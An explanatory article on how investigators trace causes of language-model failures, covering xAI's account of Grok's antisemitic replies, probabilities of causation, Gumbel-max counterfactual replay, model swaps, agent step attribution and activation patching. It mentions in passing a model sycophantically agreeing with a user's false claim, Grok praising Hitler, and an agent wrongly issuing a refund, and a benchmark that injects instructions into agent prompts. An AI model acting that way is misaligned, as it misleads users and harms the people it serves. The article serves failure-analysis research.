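|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either line is enough | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Both lines are needed | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing one line at a time would make neither line appear responsible in the first case, and would make each appear responsible for all 30 replies in the second. Removing pairs of lines distinguishes the cases, as does adding single lines to a clean prompt. With 11 instructions there are 55 pairs and 2,048 possible combinations, so an investigator usually has to choose which to try. xAI did not say whether it removed its lines one at a time or in groups.

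After deleting the whole set, xAI replayed the posts and threads that had set off the offensive replies. These had all failed at least once, which is why the company chose them, and some would probably have produced acceptable replies on a second try even with the old instructions. The fair comparison is to replay them equally often with the instructions in place. (Whether one particular reply would have been avoided is a harder question.)

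The company also claimed that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Removing lines from the prompt can't show this, because every version ran on the same model. xAI said that none of its other services using Grok models were affected, which suggests that the model did not behave this way without the added instructions. But a different model given the same instructions and threads might not have praised Hitler. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised by the posts, since developers initially train such models on unfiltered online data.

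Elon Musk, who runs xAI, blamed the model on the same day the company published its account. In a post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The two explanations are compatible, because xAI was explaining why Grok's behavior changed overnight, when the instructions had changed, while Musk was explaining why he couldn't find a prompt that avoided both "MechaHitler" and the political leanings he disliked. His failed attempts are weak evidence of a fault in the model, since he might have missed a better prompt.

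## Whether one particular failure would have been avoided

Suppose a customer loses money by acting on a wrong answer from model A with prompt P, and complains that the company should have used prompt Q. The company reruns the customer's question many times and finds that the model answers incorrectly 40 times in 100 with P and 10 times in 100 with Q. Q is clearly the better prompt for that question. But Q sometimes fails too, and nobody ran it when the customer asked, so the customer might have received a wrong answer anyway.

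The customer and the company are arguing about what statisticians call the probability of necessity. Here, it is the probability that the answer would have been right with Q, given that the company used P and the answer was wrong. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much we can learn about this probability from failure rates.

### Limits from failure rates

Suppose each prompt has a definite outcome on each of 100 occasions, although the company sees only one of the two. P fails on 40 occasions and Q on 10. Both fail on between 0 and 10 occasions, so P alone fails on between 30 and 40. Q would have avoided those 30 to 40 of P's 40 failures, so the probability of necessity is between 75% and 100%.

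With f(P) and f(Q) as the two failure rates, the general limits are

max(0, f(P) − f(Q)) / f(P) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(f(P), 1 − f(Q)) / f(P)

The formula assumes that nothing affects both the choice of prompt and the outcome, which random assignment ensures. Tian and Pearl show that these limits are the tightest possible without further assumptions. More runs make the estimates of the two failure rates more precise, but they don't make the limits converge.

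If Q failed 30 times in 100 instead of 10, both prompts could fail together on anywhere from 0 to 30 occasions. Q would then have avoided between 10 and 40 of P's 40 failures, or 25% to 100%. If the two outcomes were independent, the probability that Q would have avoided a particular P failure would be 70%, the same as Q's overall success rate. No experiment can check whether they are independent, because nobody sees both outcomes of one occasion.

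The lower limit is exact if Q never spoils an answer that P would have got right, an assumption called monotonicity. The assumption is safe in some settings, such as the test of how models reason about divisibility by 6 in *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (González and Nori, 2024), which relies on it. It holds there because making a number divisible by 3 can never stop it from being divisible by 6. Monotonicity is not guaranteed for prompt edits, which often fix some answers and break others.

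According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure more than doubled the risk of harm. The lower limit is then above 50%, which meets the standard of "more probable than not". If Q fails 10% of the time, P quadruples the risk, so the customer would win under this rule. If Q fails 30% of the time, the customer would lose, although the true probability could be anything from 25% to 100%.

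### Narrowing the limits

The failure rates should be for the kind of question the customer asked. Suppose the rates of 40% and 30% are averages over two equally common kinds of question. On billing questions, P fails 70% of the time and Q 10%. On shipping questions, P fails 10% of the time and Q 50%. For a failed billing question, the limits are 86% to 100%, much narrower than the 25% to 100% from the averages. For a failed shipping question, they are 0% to 100%. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower limits from measured characteristics in this way. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows them by adding partial knowledge of what causes what.

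Records of what people chose can also help. Tian and Pearl give an invented lawsuit over a drug. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 without it, so the lower limit is only 12.5%. Outside the experiment, 2 of the 1,000 patients who chose the drug died, and 28 of the 1,000 who avoided it. The experiment implies that 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if none had taken the drug, and 28 deaths occurred among those who avoided it. Both patients who died after taking it would therefore have survived without it. A company whose users choose between P and Q could likewise combine its logs with a randomized test, though it would need far more than two failures to trust the result.

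Sampling error also affects the limits, and *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) addresses how much data such estimates need. If the company sees 12 failures in 30 runs with P and 3 in 30 with Q, it estimates the lower limit at 75%, with a 95% interval of about 20% to 92%. With ten times as many runs and the same failure rates, the interval narrows to 64% to 83%.

Once the company has fixed the question, the model and the settings, little remains to measure except the random numbers the software used to pick each token. Several researchers have held those numbers fixed too, to try to determine whether a particular failure would have been avoided.

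### Reusing the random numbers

Their method depends on a way of choosing tokens called Gumbel-max sampling. At each step, the software

1. takes the logarithm of each token's probability,
2. draws a separate random number for each token from the Gumbel distribution, by calculating −ln(−ln u) for a u chosen evenly between 0 and 1,
3. adds the two, and
4. picks the token with the highest total.

Each token is chosen with exactly its own probability, so the output frequencies are the same as with any other correct sampler. To find out what Q would have produced, the software repeats the steps with Q's probabilities and the same random numbers.

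Suppose the customer asked how many days they had to return an item, and the model could answer only "30", "60" or "90". The correct answer is "30".

| | "30" | "60" | "90" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with P | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Its logarithm | −0.51 | −1.39 | −1.90 |
| Random number | 0.20 | 1.50 | −0.30 |
| Total with P | −0.31 | **0.11** | −2.20 |
| Probability with Q | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| Its logarithm | −0.11 | −2.81 | −3.22 |
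| Total with Q | **0.09** | −1.31 | −3.52 |

With these random numbers, the model answers "60" with P and "30" with Q, so Q would have avoided the failure. If the random number for "60" had been 3.10, its total would have been 1.71 with P and 0.29 with Q. The model would then have answered "60" with either prompt, so Q would not have avoided the failure.

In this example, switching from P to Q never makes a right answer wrong. Gumbel-max sampling has a property called counterfactual stability: the choice can change only to a token whose probability has risen by a larger factor than that of the original choice. Only "30" becomes more probable with Q, so whenever the model answers "30" with P, it also does so with Q. Q therefore fails only when P also fails, and the probability of necessity is 75%, the lower limit.

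*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) implements this in two open 8-billion-parameter models. The software saves the state of the random number generator at every token, so that a rerun can start partway through an answer with the right random numbers. Restarting the generator from its original seed at that point would match the numbers to the wrong tokens.

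In one experiment, researchers changed one token in each of the answers to 2,000 questions and regenerated the rest. The new text stayed closer to the original when they reused the old random numbers than when they drew new ones, but it could still change a great deal. In a story about a Captain Lyra who loses everyone she loves, renaming her Maeve left the next sentence intact but led to a happy ending where she reunites with a lost love. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of her ship changed only the last few words.

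An investigator often has a failed answer but no record of the random numbers used to generate it. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) reconstruct plausible numbers in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. At each position in the text, they draw a random winning total for the token that appeared and lower totals for all the other tokens, then subtract each token's log probability to get its random number. Many sets of numbers fit the same text and can lead to different outcomes, so the investigator has to repeat the procedure to estimate the probability that the failure would have been avoided. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) simplifies the calculation and uses the recovered numbers to control how closely new text resembles a reference text.

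Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model and kept the prompt fixed. One of their edits was meant to teach a small model, GPT2-XL, that the Louvre is in Rome. When they replayed continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences with the recovered random numbers, the edited model's text differed from the original by 10–15%, and this edit was among the most precise they tried. When they replayed 75 sentences that had placed the Louvre in Paris, the edited model moved it to Rome in only 54.6% of them. If Gumbel-max correctly describes the sampler, these differences come from the edit and not from a new random draw, because the replays use the same random numbers.

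### What sharing random numbers changes

Sharing random numbers also reduces the number of samples needed to compare models. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) used the same numbers for different models answering the same questions. Reaching a given precision took 40% fewer samples for Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on computer science questions, and up to 75% fewer for very similar models. Chance tends to affect the models' answers in the same direction, which removes some of the noise from the difference between their scores. The benefit disappears when two models are very different.

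This method leaves averages unchanged but changes quantities that depend on how outcomes are paired, such as win rates. Suppose two models each give the better of two possible answers half the time. With separate random numbers, each model beats the other in 25% of comparisons, but with shared numbers and Gumbel-max sampling, they always give the same answer, so neither wins. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in an experiment with 500 questions and a language model as judge. An 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed copy of it tied for first place when the random numbers were separate, but the original alone ranked first when they were shared.

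The probability of necessity also depends on how the random numbers for the two prompts are paired. In the next table, the software draws a whole number from 1 to 100 for each run. P fails if its number is 40 or lower, and Q fails if its number is 10 or lower. One pairing gives Q the same number as P, and the other gives Q 101 minus P's number.

| Number drawn for P | P | Q with the same number | Q with the mirrored number |
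|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | fails | fails | succeeds |
| 11–40 | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| 41–90 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| 91–100 | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| Failures per 100 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

The failure rates are the same under both pairings. But if the customer's run drew a 7, Q would have failed with the same number and succeeded with the mirrored one. Q would have avoided 75% of P's failures with the same numbers and 100% with the mirrored ones.

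The effect of reusing the same random number depends on how the sampler was written. A programmer could have made low numbers produce right answers with Q and wrong ones with P, and no user would notice. Both Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that output probabilities alone don't determine the counterfactual. They choose Gumbel-max partly because it keeps the new text close to the old. Chatzi and colleagues also tried another standard sampler, which lines the tokens up in a fixed order and uses one random number to pick a point along the line. Its replays resembled the originals less than the Gumbel-max replays did.

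### Simply running the new prompt

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, treats the choice of each token as truly random, so no occasion has a fixed but hidden outcome for every prompt. The failed run then reveals only what happened with P. Every token of the answer depends on the prompt, so a different prompt means a new draw for all of them. To find out what Q might have produced, the investigator only needs to run Q. If Q fails 10% of the time, the probability that it would have avoided the failure is 90%.

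Beckers argues that this is how people intend language models to work. Computers do produce their "random" numbers by a fixed procedure, sometimes starting from the time of day. If that procedure counted, the answer Q would have given could differ between Tuesday and Wednesday, although nobody asking the question cares about the day.

He also finds that Gumbel-max imposes more than stability. In one example, a model has three possible outputs, and the one it produced is impossible under the new prompt. The new prompt gives the other two outputs probabilities of 40% and 60%, but reusing the Gumbel numbers gives 35% and 65%. The original output doesn't seem to justify this shift. Beckers shows how to impose stability without assuming a particular sampler, by ruling out the outputs that stability forbids and keeping the probabilities of the rest in the same proportion to each other.

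He calls the probabilities in the traditional approach "entirely unbounded", and gives two hidden mechanisms that fit the same failure rates but imply probabilities of 0% and 100%. His example works only if the new prompt fails at least as often as the old one. If it fails less often, the lower limit on the probability is above zero.

The table compares the approaches and includes a third case, in which the edit has no effect on the failure rate. The middle row assumes the model has only two possible answers, one right and one wrong.

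| Probability that Q would have avoided the failure | P 40%, Q 10% | P 40%, Q 30% | P 40%, Q 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rates alone | 75–100% | 25–100% | 0–100% |
| Same Gumbel numbers | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Beckers | 90% | 70% | 60% |

The last column shows the main drawback of Beckers's approach. Adding a space to P might leave every probability unchanged, yet the edit would "avoid" 60% of failures because the model gets another try. The 70% in the middle column is therefore only 10 points better than an edit that does nothing. But his method works with any model an investigator can run, needs no access to the sampler, and gives a figure that others can check by repeating the runs.

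Reusing the random numbers separates the effect of the edit from the chance involved in a new draw, so an edit that leaves the probabilities unchanged isn't credited with avoiding the failure. But it requires access to the token probabilities, and a definite answer also requires the original random numbers. The result also depends on the choice of sampler, which can't be justified from the failure rates. Stability favors answers close to the original, which Beckers considers a drawback when looking for small prompt changes that would have made a large difference. In long answers, reusing the numbers helps less once one token differs, because they are then applied to different text.

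### What to report about one incident

The company can tell its customer that the question fails 40% of the time with P and 10% with Q, and say how many runs each figure is based on. It can add that Q would probably have avoided the failure, since the probability is at least 75%, subject to sampling error. Beckers's figure always lies within Tian and Pearl's limits, so this statement holds whoever is right about hidden outcomes. If Q failed 30% of the time, the company should give the range of 25% to 100% and not say whether Q would probably have helped. It can give a figure of 70% only if it explains that this is how often a fresh run of Q would have succeeded, and that a fresh run of P would have succeeded 60% of the time.

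The claim "Q would have prevented this" is justified if Q never fails on the question, but a short test can't establish that. After 30 clean runs, Q might still fail occasionally, so the lower limit on the probability that it would have prevented the failure would be only about 75%. After 300 clean runs, the limit would be about 97%.

If the company runs its own sampler and saved the random numbers, it can also report what Q produces with the same numbers. It should name the sampler, since another one with the same failure rates might give a different answer. Without failure rates from xAI, outsiders can't calculate even a lower limit on the chance that any one of Grok's offensive replies would have been avoided.

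## Replaying the same input with another model or a corrected step

A company that compares its models by their failure rates in thousands of logged answers, instead of running an experiment, will often draw the wrong conclusion. Users choose which model and prompt to try, and they tend to change both after a failure.

### Why logs mislead

Suppose half of the company's questions are easy and half are hard. Model A with prompt P fails on 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, which averages to its usual 40%. Model B with prompt Q fails on 2% of the easy ones and 14% of the hard ones, which averages to 8%. The staff try A with P on every question. When the answer is wrong, they rewrite the prompt as Q and switch to B.

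A fails on 40 of 100 questions on the first try, 5 of them easy and 35 hard. B with Q then fails on 12.5% of those 40. This logged failure rate for B with Q is more than 50% too high, because B only receives questions that A got wrong.

Retrying also makes useless changes look helpful, because A would have answered 15 of the 40 failed questions correctly if the staff had run it with P again.

An analyst can sometimes correct for this. If the log records which questions were hard, the analyst can calculate the failure rate for each kind of question and weight it by how common that kind is:

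failure rate of B with Q = sum over kinds k of (share of all questions that are of kind k) × (failure rate of B with Q on kind k)

This gives ½ × 2% + ½ × 14% = 8%, the right answer. But the calculation works only if the log records everything that influenced both the choice of model and the outcome. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and other logged information are enough when software routes queries between models. They also point out that often only some outputs have labels, and those outputs may not be typical.

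The staff always changed the prompt and the model together, never one alone, so it's impossible to tell from the log how much of the improvement came from each, even with adjustment.

Replay means running recorded inputs again with one part of the system replaced. To compare two models, a company can draw a random sample of logged prompts, including ones that succeeded, and run each prompt equally often on both models, so that neither gets a harder set of questions.

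### Old prompts on a new model

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, used replay to find out why people got better results from the image generator DALL-E 3 than from its predecessor, DALL-E 2. Each of 1,893 participants saw one of 15 target images and had at least ten attempts to reproduce it by writing prompts. The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote the prompts. Participants did not know which model they had. Each received $4, and the top 20% earned an $8 bonus.

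The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten images from it and comparing each with the target image using CLIP, a neural network that represents an image as a list of numbers. The score was the average cosine similarity between the generated images' lists and the target's, where 1 means that two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people using DALL-E 2, or about 0.19 standard deviations.

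The DALL-E 3 group also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, so the gain might have come from the model, the prompts or both. To separate the two effects, Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts on both models. They did all the reruns in the same period, several weeks after the experiment, so that any changes to the models over time would not distort the comparison. The table shows each combination's gain over DALL-E 2 running its own users' prompts.

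| Gain in similarity | Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | Prompts written for DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Run on DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0.0020 |
| Run on DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 | 0.0164 |

Running the old prompts on the new model gained 0.0084, which the researchers call the model effect. Replacing them with prompts written for DALL-E 3 gained another 0.0079, the prompting effect. Each effect accounts for about half of the total gain.

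The estimate that prompting accounts for half of the gain is quite uncertain. The model effect comes from running the same prompts on two models, which removes differences between prompt writers, but the prompting effect comes from comparing two groups of people. Its p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, or 6% to 90% of the total gain.

The split also depends on the order of the changes, as it generally does when effects interact. Here the model changes first and the prompts second, which suits a company that wants to know what it would gain by upgrading without changing its prompts. This order credits prompting with any benefit that requires both the new prompts and the new model. In the opposite order, the new prompts add only 0.0020 on DALL-E 2 and the upgrade then adds 0.0144, so prompting's share drops from 48% to 12%.

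Jahani and colleagues conclude that better prompts help only if the model can use the extra detail. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests. The gain of 0.0020 was not significant (p = 0.56), and the implied interval runs from about −0.005 to 0.009, so the prompts might have helped DALL-E 2 as much as they helped DALL-E 3.

The group whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote gained only 0.0069 over DALL-E 2, 58% less than the main DALL-E 3 group gained. GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or changed the meaning of the prompts. DALL-E 3's API rewrote prompts by default, and users couldn't see the changes. The researchers instructed the API to leave the main group's prompts alone, but it still changed some of them. Anyone replaying a prompt through a commercial service should check that the model receives the text they sent, because the prompt may have changed along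 with the model.

### What a model swap leaves open

If a failure disappears when the company replays the same input on model B, the company knows that switching to B would help, but not what is wrong with model A. B may differ from A in its training text, number of parameters and kind of training, and the swap changes all of these at once.

If model B fails on the same input, model A may still be the cause of its own error, since both models may have learned the same mistake, as with the chewing gum myth.

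Researchers who can train models can swap one stage of training at a time. Developers usually pretrain a model to predict a huge amount of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated which stage gives models cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question.

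The researchers fine-tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction dataset (Tulu-2 for OLMo, Flan for T5) and on the other model's. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training examples. They then measured 32 biases by comparing answers to a neutral prompt and one designed to trigger the bias, and scored each bias from −1 to 1.

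If fine-tuning data caused the biases, models trained on the same instructions should have had similar scores. If pretraining caused them, models with the same base should have been more alike. The table shows the average distance between the models' lists of 32 scores.

| Models grouped by | Distance within groups | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Instruction data | 1.24 | 1.28 |
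| Random assignment | 1.25 | 1.27 |

The pretrained base mattered more than the instruction data. For example, OLMo and T5 had opposite tendencies on a test of whether a believable conclusion makes an argument seem valid, and most of the retrained models kept their base's tendency. The same overall pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. But models with different bases were only about 12% further apart than models with the same base, so other factors accounted for much of the variation.

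Itzhak and colleagues found that some biases nearly vanished with one fine-tuning seed and were much stronger with another, although the model and data were the same. Bias scores averaged over the three seeds correlated only moderately with those of the original fine-tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). A developer who fine-tunes a model once and finds a new error should therefore repeat the training with other seeds before blaming the data.

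"Pretraining" still covers several possible causes in this experiment, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in the text they learned from. The researchers also saved money by using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, and by cutting Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Both choices could have weakened the effect of fine-tuning. Still, the results suggest that a company should replay failures on a model with a different pretrained base, since two models built on the same base are more likely to share a weakness.

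### When the model writes part of its own prompt

Replay gets harder when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as search or a database. What it writes at one step becomes part of its prompt at the next. If something it wrote at step 3 leads to a mistake at step 10, the cause is a part of the prompt that the model itself wrote.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured how much a model's own mistakes affect its later work. Each model had a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. A model that was right 99% of the time on every turn would have an even chance of getting through 69 turns without an error. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B,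 fell below 50% within 15 turns.

The models might have struggled because the conversation had become long, or because it contained their earlier mistakes. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length contributed to the decline. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added errors. Larger models were just as susceptible to their earlier mistakes as smaller ones, but models that reasoned before answering were not affected by them.

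### Correcting one step

To find out which step made an agent fail, an investigator can correct one step, keep everything before it, and let the agent continue from there. If the task now succeeds, that step is a decisive error. Correcting the final answer makes almost any task succeed, so researchers usually look for the earliest decisive error. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, write this as

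t* = the smallest t for which the original run fails and the run with step t corrected succeeds

The first wrong step isn't always decisive, because an agent may correct it later or never use it. The step that does the damage may also just carry out an earlier decision. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of an agent that issues a refund it shouldn't have, where the mistake usually lies in a step before the refund.

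Suppose the company's agent wrongly refunds a customer. At step 2 it misreads the purchase date, but at step 3 it checks the order again and corrects the date. At step 4 it has to choose between two versions of the returns policy and picks the old one, as it does 40% of the time. It then concludes that the return is in time and issues the refund. The table shows what would happen if the company restarted the agent many times after each wrong step.

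| Step | Successes per 100 with the step as recorded | Successes per 100 with the step corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Misreads the purchase date | 60 | 60 |
| 4. Opens the old policy | 0 | 100 |
| 5. Decides the return is in time | 0 | 100 |
| 6. Issues the refund | 0 | 100 |

Step 4 is the earliest step whose correction makes a difference. But an investigator who corrected each step and reran the agent once from there would have a 60% chance of blaming step 2, because rerunning from step 2 also gives the agent another chance to choose the right policy at step 4. The investigator can avoid this mistake by also rerunning from the same point without the correction and comparing the success rates. Shah's method similarly measures how an intervention shifts the distribution of outcomes, though he tested it only on artificial systems with known causes.

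A good correction changes only the mistake. At step 4, the investigator could replace the old policy with the new one, or could also add a note explaining that the refund is too late. The note might make the rerun succeed even if the agent would have misread the new policy without it, so a success would be weaker evidence about the original choice.

Some failures have no decisive step, because the run could still have succeeded when it ended. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents serving simulated customers of an airline and a shop. After each change an agent made to the database, they checked whether the right actions could still produce the desired result. Only 66 of 596 failed runs contained a change that made success impossible. In most of the others, the agent stopped too early, for example by handing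 the customer over to a human.

### Finding the step by reading the log

Rerunning agents is slow and expensive, so many researchers ask a language model to read the log and name the step responsible. *AgentHallu* tests this on 693 runs from seven agent systems, 443 of which ended in a false answer. Given the whole log, the best of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the right step 41.1% of the time, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. GPT-5 reached 42.7% when it read one step at a time, but this used more than three times as many tokens. Tool-use errors were the hardest to locate, and the five commercial models averaged 11.6% on them.

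These figures probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary logs, because Liu and colleagues excluded runs on which four language models had all agreed. The correct answers are also somewhat uncertain. Liu and colleagues define the responsible step by rerunning, but their annotators identified it by reading the log with help from language models, and initially agreed only 77.9% of the time.

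*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to organize the log into subtasks and trace how information passed between steps. The model then ignores errors that the agent later corrected, like the one in step 2 of the refund. This method identified the right step in 52% of 126 logs from automatically generated agent systems and 29% of 58 logs from a hand-built one. The logs come from Who&When, a benchmark introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). With only 58 logs, the 95% interval around 29% runs from about 19% to 42%.

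A competing method that reruns each task many times did better on the hand-built system, at 41%, but used nearly eight times as many tokens. Wang and colleagues call their final stage "counterfactual attribution", but in it the language model only reasons about what a correction would have done. They also assume that each failure has a single root cause, so they don't show whether their method works when several small errors together cause a failure.

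A method can score well on this kind of test without analyzing the failure. In Naagarajan and Streif's data, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, largely because runs with no decisive step were labeled, by convention, at the point where the agent gave up. On failures with a decisive step that replay could confirm, this rule did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that uses only a step's position.

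Another way to get reliable labels is to insert an error into a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark, does this by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the agent continue. The cause is then known, but the insertion can leave traces that reveal where the error is. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) trained a simple classifier that read the agent's reasoning one step at a time and couldn't compare steps. It still found the inserted error in all 311 runs of one agent and 95% of 3,276 runs of another. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found it in only 56% to 59% of the 311 runs.

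In those 311 runs, the agent's recorded reasoning nearly always stopped right after the inserted error. Xu and Gao fine-tuned language models on the benchmark, and these models learned to rely on this pattern and scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the fine-tuned models lost 31 to 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 9.

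Natural failures lack these traces. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a classifier that saw only the words of the current step located 66% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 located 48% of inserted errors and 55% of natural ones. A company choosing a tool to diagnose its own agents should therefore test it on natural failures, ideally ones the company has confirmed by rerunning.

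### Restoring the moment before the mistake

Rerunning from the middle of a task requires restoring the files, databases and other software as well as the text. If the company's agent has already issued a refund by mistake, deleting that step from the conversation doesn't return the money, so the agent would continue with a history that doesn't match what happened. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out that measuring the full effect of such a mistake requires going back to before it happened, or correcting both the history and the database.

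Restored copies can also differ from the original run in ways that are hard to see. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 moments from simulated tasks in which tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed script in place of a language model, so any differences had to come from the environment. Copies restored from the same moment always behaved identically to one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

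The saved files had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once the researchers also restored that position, all 24 copies matched the original. The final grade was the same in every case, so someone checking only whether the task succeeded would have missed the problem. The researchers therefore recommend restarting from the saved moment without any edit and checking that the result matches the original run. If an exact match isn't possible, as often happens with commercial models, the investigator can check that repeated restarts succeed about as often as the original system.

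A decisive step shows where a run went wrong but not whether to blame the prompt or the model. The company can treat everything the agent had received by step 4 as the prompt, restore the run to that point, and continue it with each model. If model B also opens the old policy 40% of the time, the search results may be misleading, or the models may share a weakness. Editing the search results and running both models again would help distinguish these explanations.

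Model B would, however, continue from model A's reasoning as if B had written it, which can affect B's behavior. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models saw the same wrong claims attributed to different sources. The models explicitly corrected a claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or stored memory than when it appeared to come from their own reasoning. The company should therefore also let model B do the whole task from the beginning, since B might never have written the history that led A to its mistake.

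## Checking the model's knowledge and intervening on its internal computation

Replaying a failure on a second model doesn't show what went wrong inside the first. A simple way to start is to check whether the first model can answer the question at all. Suppose a user writes that they think the capital of Switzerland is Geneva, and the model agrees. The investigator then asks the model "What is the capital of Switzerland?" many times, with nothing else in the prompt. If it nearly always answers "Bern", the error wasn't due to ignorance, and something in the longer prompt must have contributed. If it usually answers "Geneva" too, the user's remark wasn't needed to produce the error, and removing it probably won't help.

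Some facts, such as a company's returns policy, can reach the model only through the prompt. For these, the equivalent check is to ask the question with only the correct page in the prompt.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) ran this check on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 47,000 questions from the TriviaQA and Natural Questions datasets. Each question came after three worked examples, and each model answered it six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. The models got about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions and one third of the Natural Questions right all six times. They got most of the others wrong all six times, and fewer than 6% of questions had mixed results.

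The researchers then took the questions a model had always got right and asked them again with four kinds of prompt. The table gives the range of error rates across the three models.

| Prompt | What it adds | Errors on TriviaQA | Errors on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Ordinary requests and instructions | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| Truthful | An instruction to be accurate | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
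| Persona | A particular manner, such as a hesitant user | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice-Bob | A story, with typos, about a weak student who only needs to pass | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |

A Llama model first answered that Greenland's national animal was the polar bear, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox after being told to be truthful and accurate.

Chance explains only a small part of these errors. If the model occasionally failed a question at random, that question would often have had mixed results in the first test. Very few questions had mixed results, so repeating that test should produce errors on at most about 1% of the "known" questions from TriviaQA and 3% of those from Natural Questions.

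It is less clear which part of the new prompts caused the errors. The story about the weak student was meant to encourage mistakes, but it produced only slightly more of them than the ordinary requests did. All four kinds of prompt also had one worked example instead of three, and that change alone might have caused many of the errors. A good control would be the original question with one worked example and no added instruction.

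The model also influenced which questions were answered wrongly. With two kinds of prompt on the same model, 29% to 47% of the questions answered wrongly with either prompt were answered wrongly with both. If the errors had fallen on known questions at random, the overlap would have been below 8%. But different models shared only 9% to 16% of their errors, even on questions that both could answer. Each model therefore seems to have its own set of questions that it can answer but may get wrong when the prompt changes.

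To check that their test measured knowledge, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which changes a model's internal numbers while it answers. They averaged these numbers over wrong answers and over right answers, then added a multiple of the difference between the averages when the model answered new questions. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of the other errors. Steering supplies no new facts, so the gap suggests that the two groups of questions differ in what the model has stored about them. This is weaker evidence about any single question, since steering left about four in five of the errors on known questions uncorrected. If a small change of prompt made the model lose a right answer, almost any disturbance might also restore it, so steering in a random direction would be a useful comparison.

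The model's confidence is a poor substitute for the knowledge check. Models made between 9% and 43% of their errors on known questions with high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty.

### Copying one activation across

If the model has learned the answer but gives a wrong one in context, an investigator with access to its weights can look for the part of the computation where the error arises. The models discussed here process text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and a block called an MLP, which processes each position separately. The numbers these components produce on a particular run are called activations.

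Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend choosing two similar prompts that lead to different answers. In an invented example, the failing prompt is "I think the capital of Switzerland is Geneva. The capital of Switzerland is", and the model continues with "Geneva". The working prompt has "lovely" in place of the first "Geneva", and the model continues with "Bern". The investigator

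1. runs the working prompt and saves its activations,
2. runs the failing prompt and records the output,
3. runs the failing prompt again, but overwrites one component's activation with the saved one and lets the later layers continue from there,
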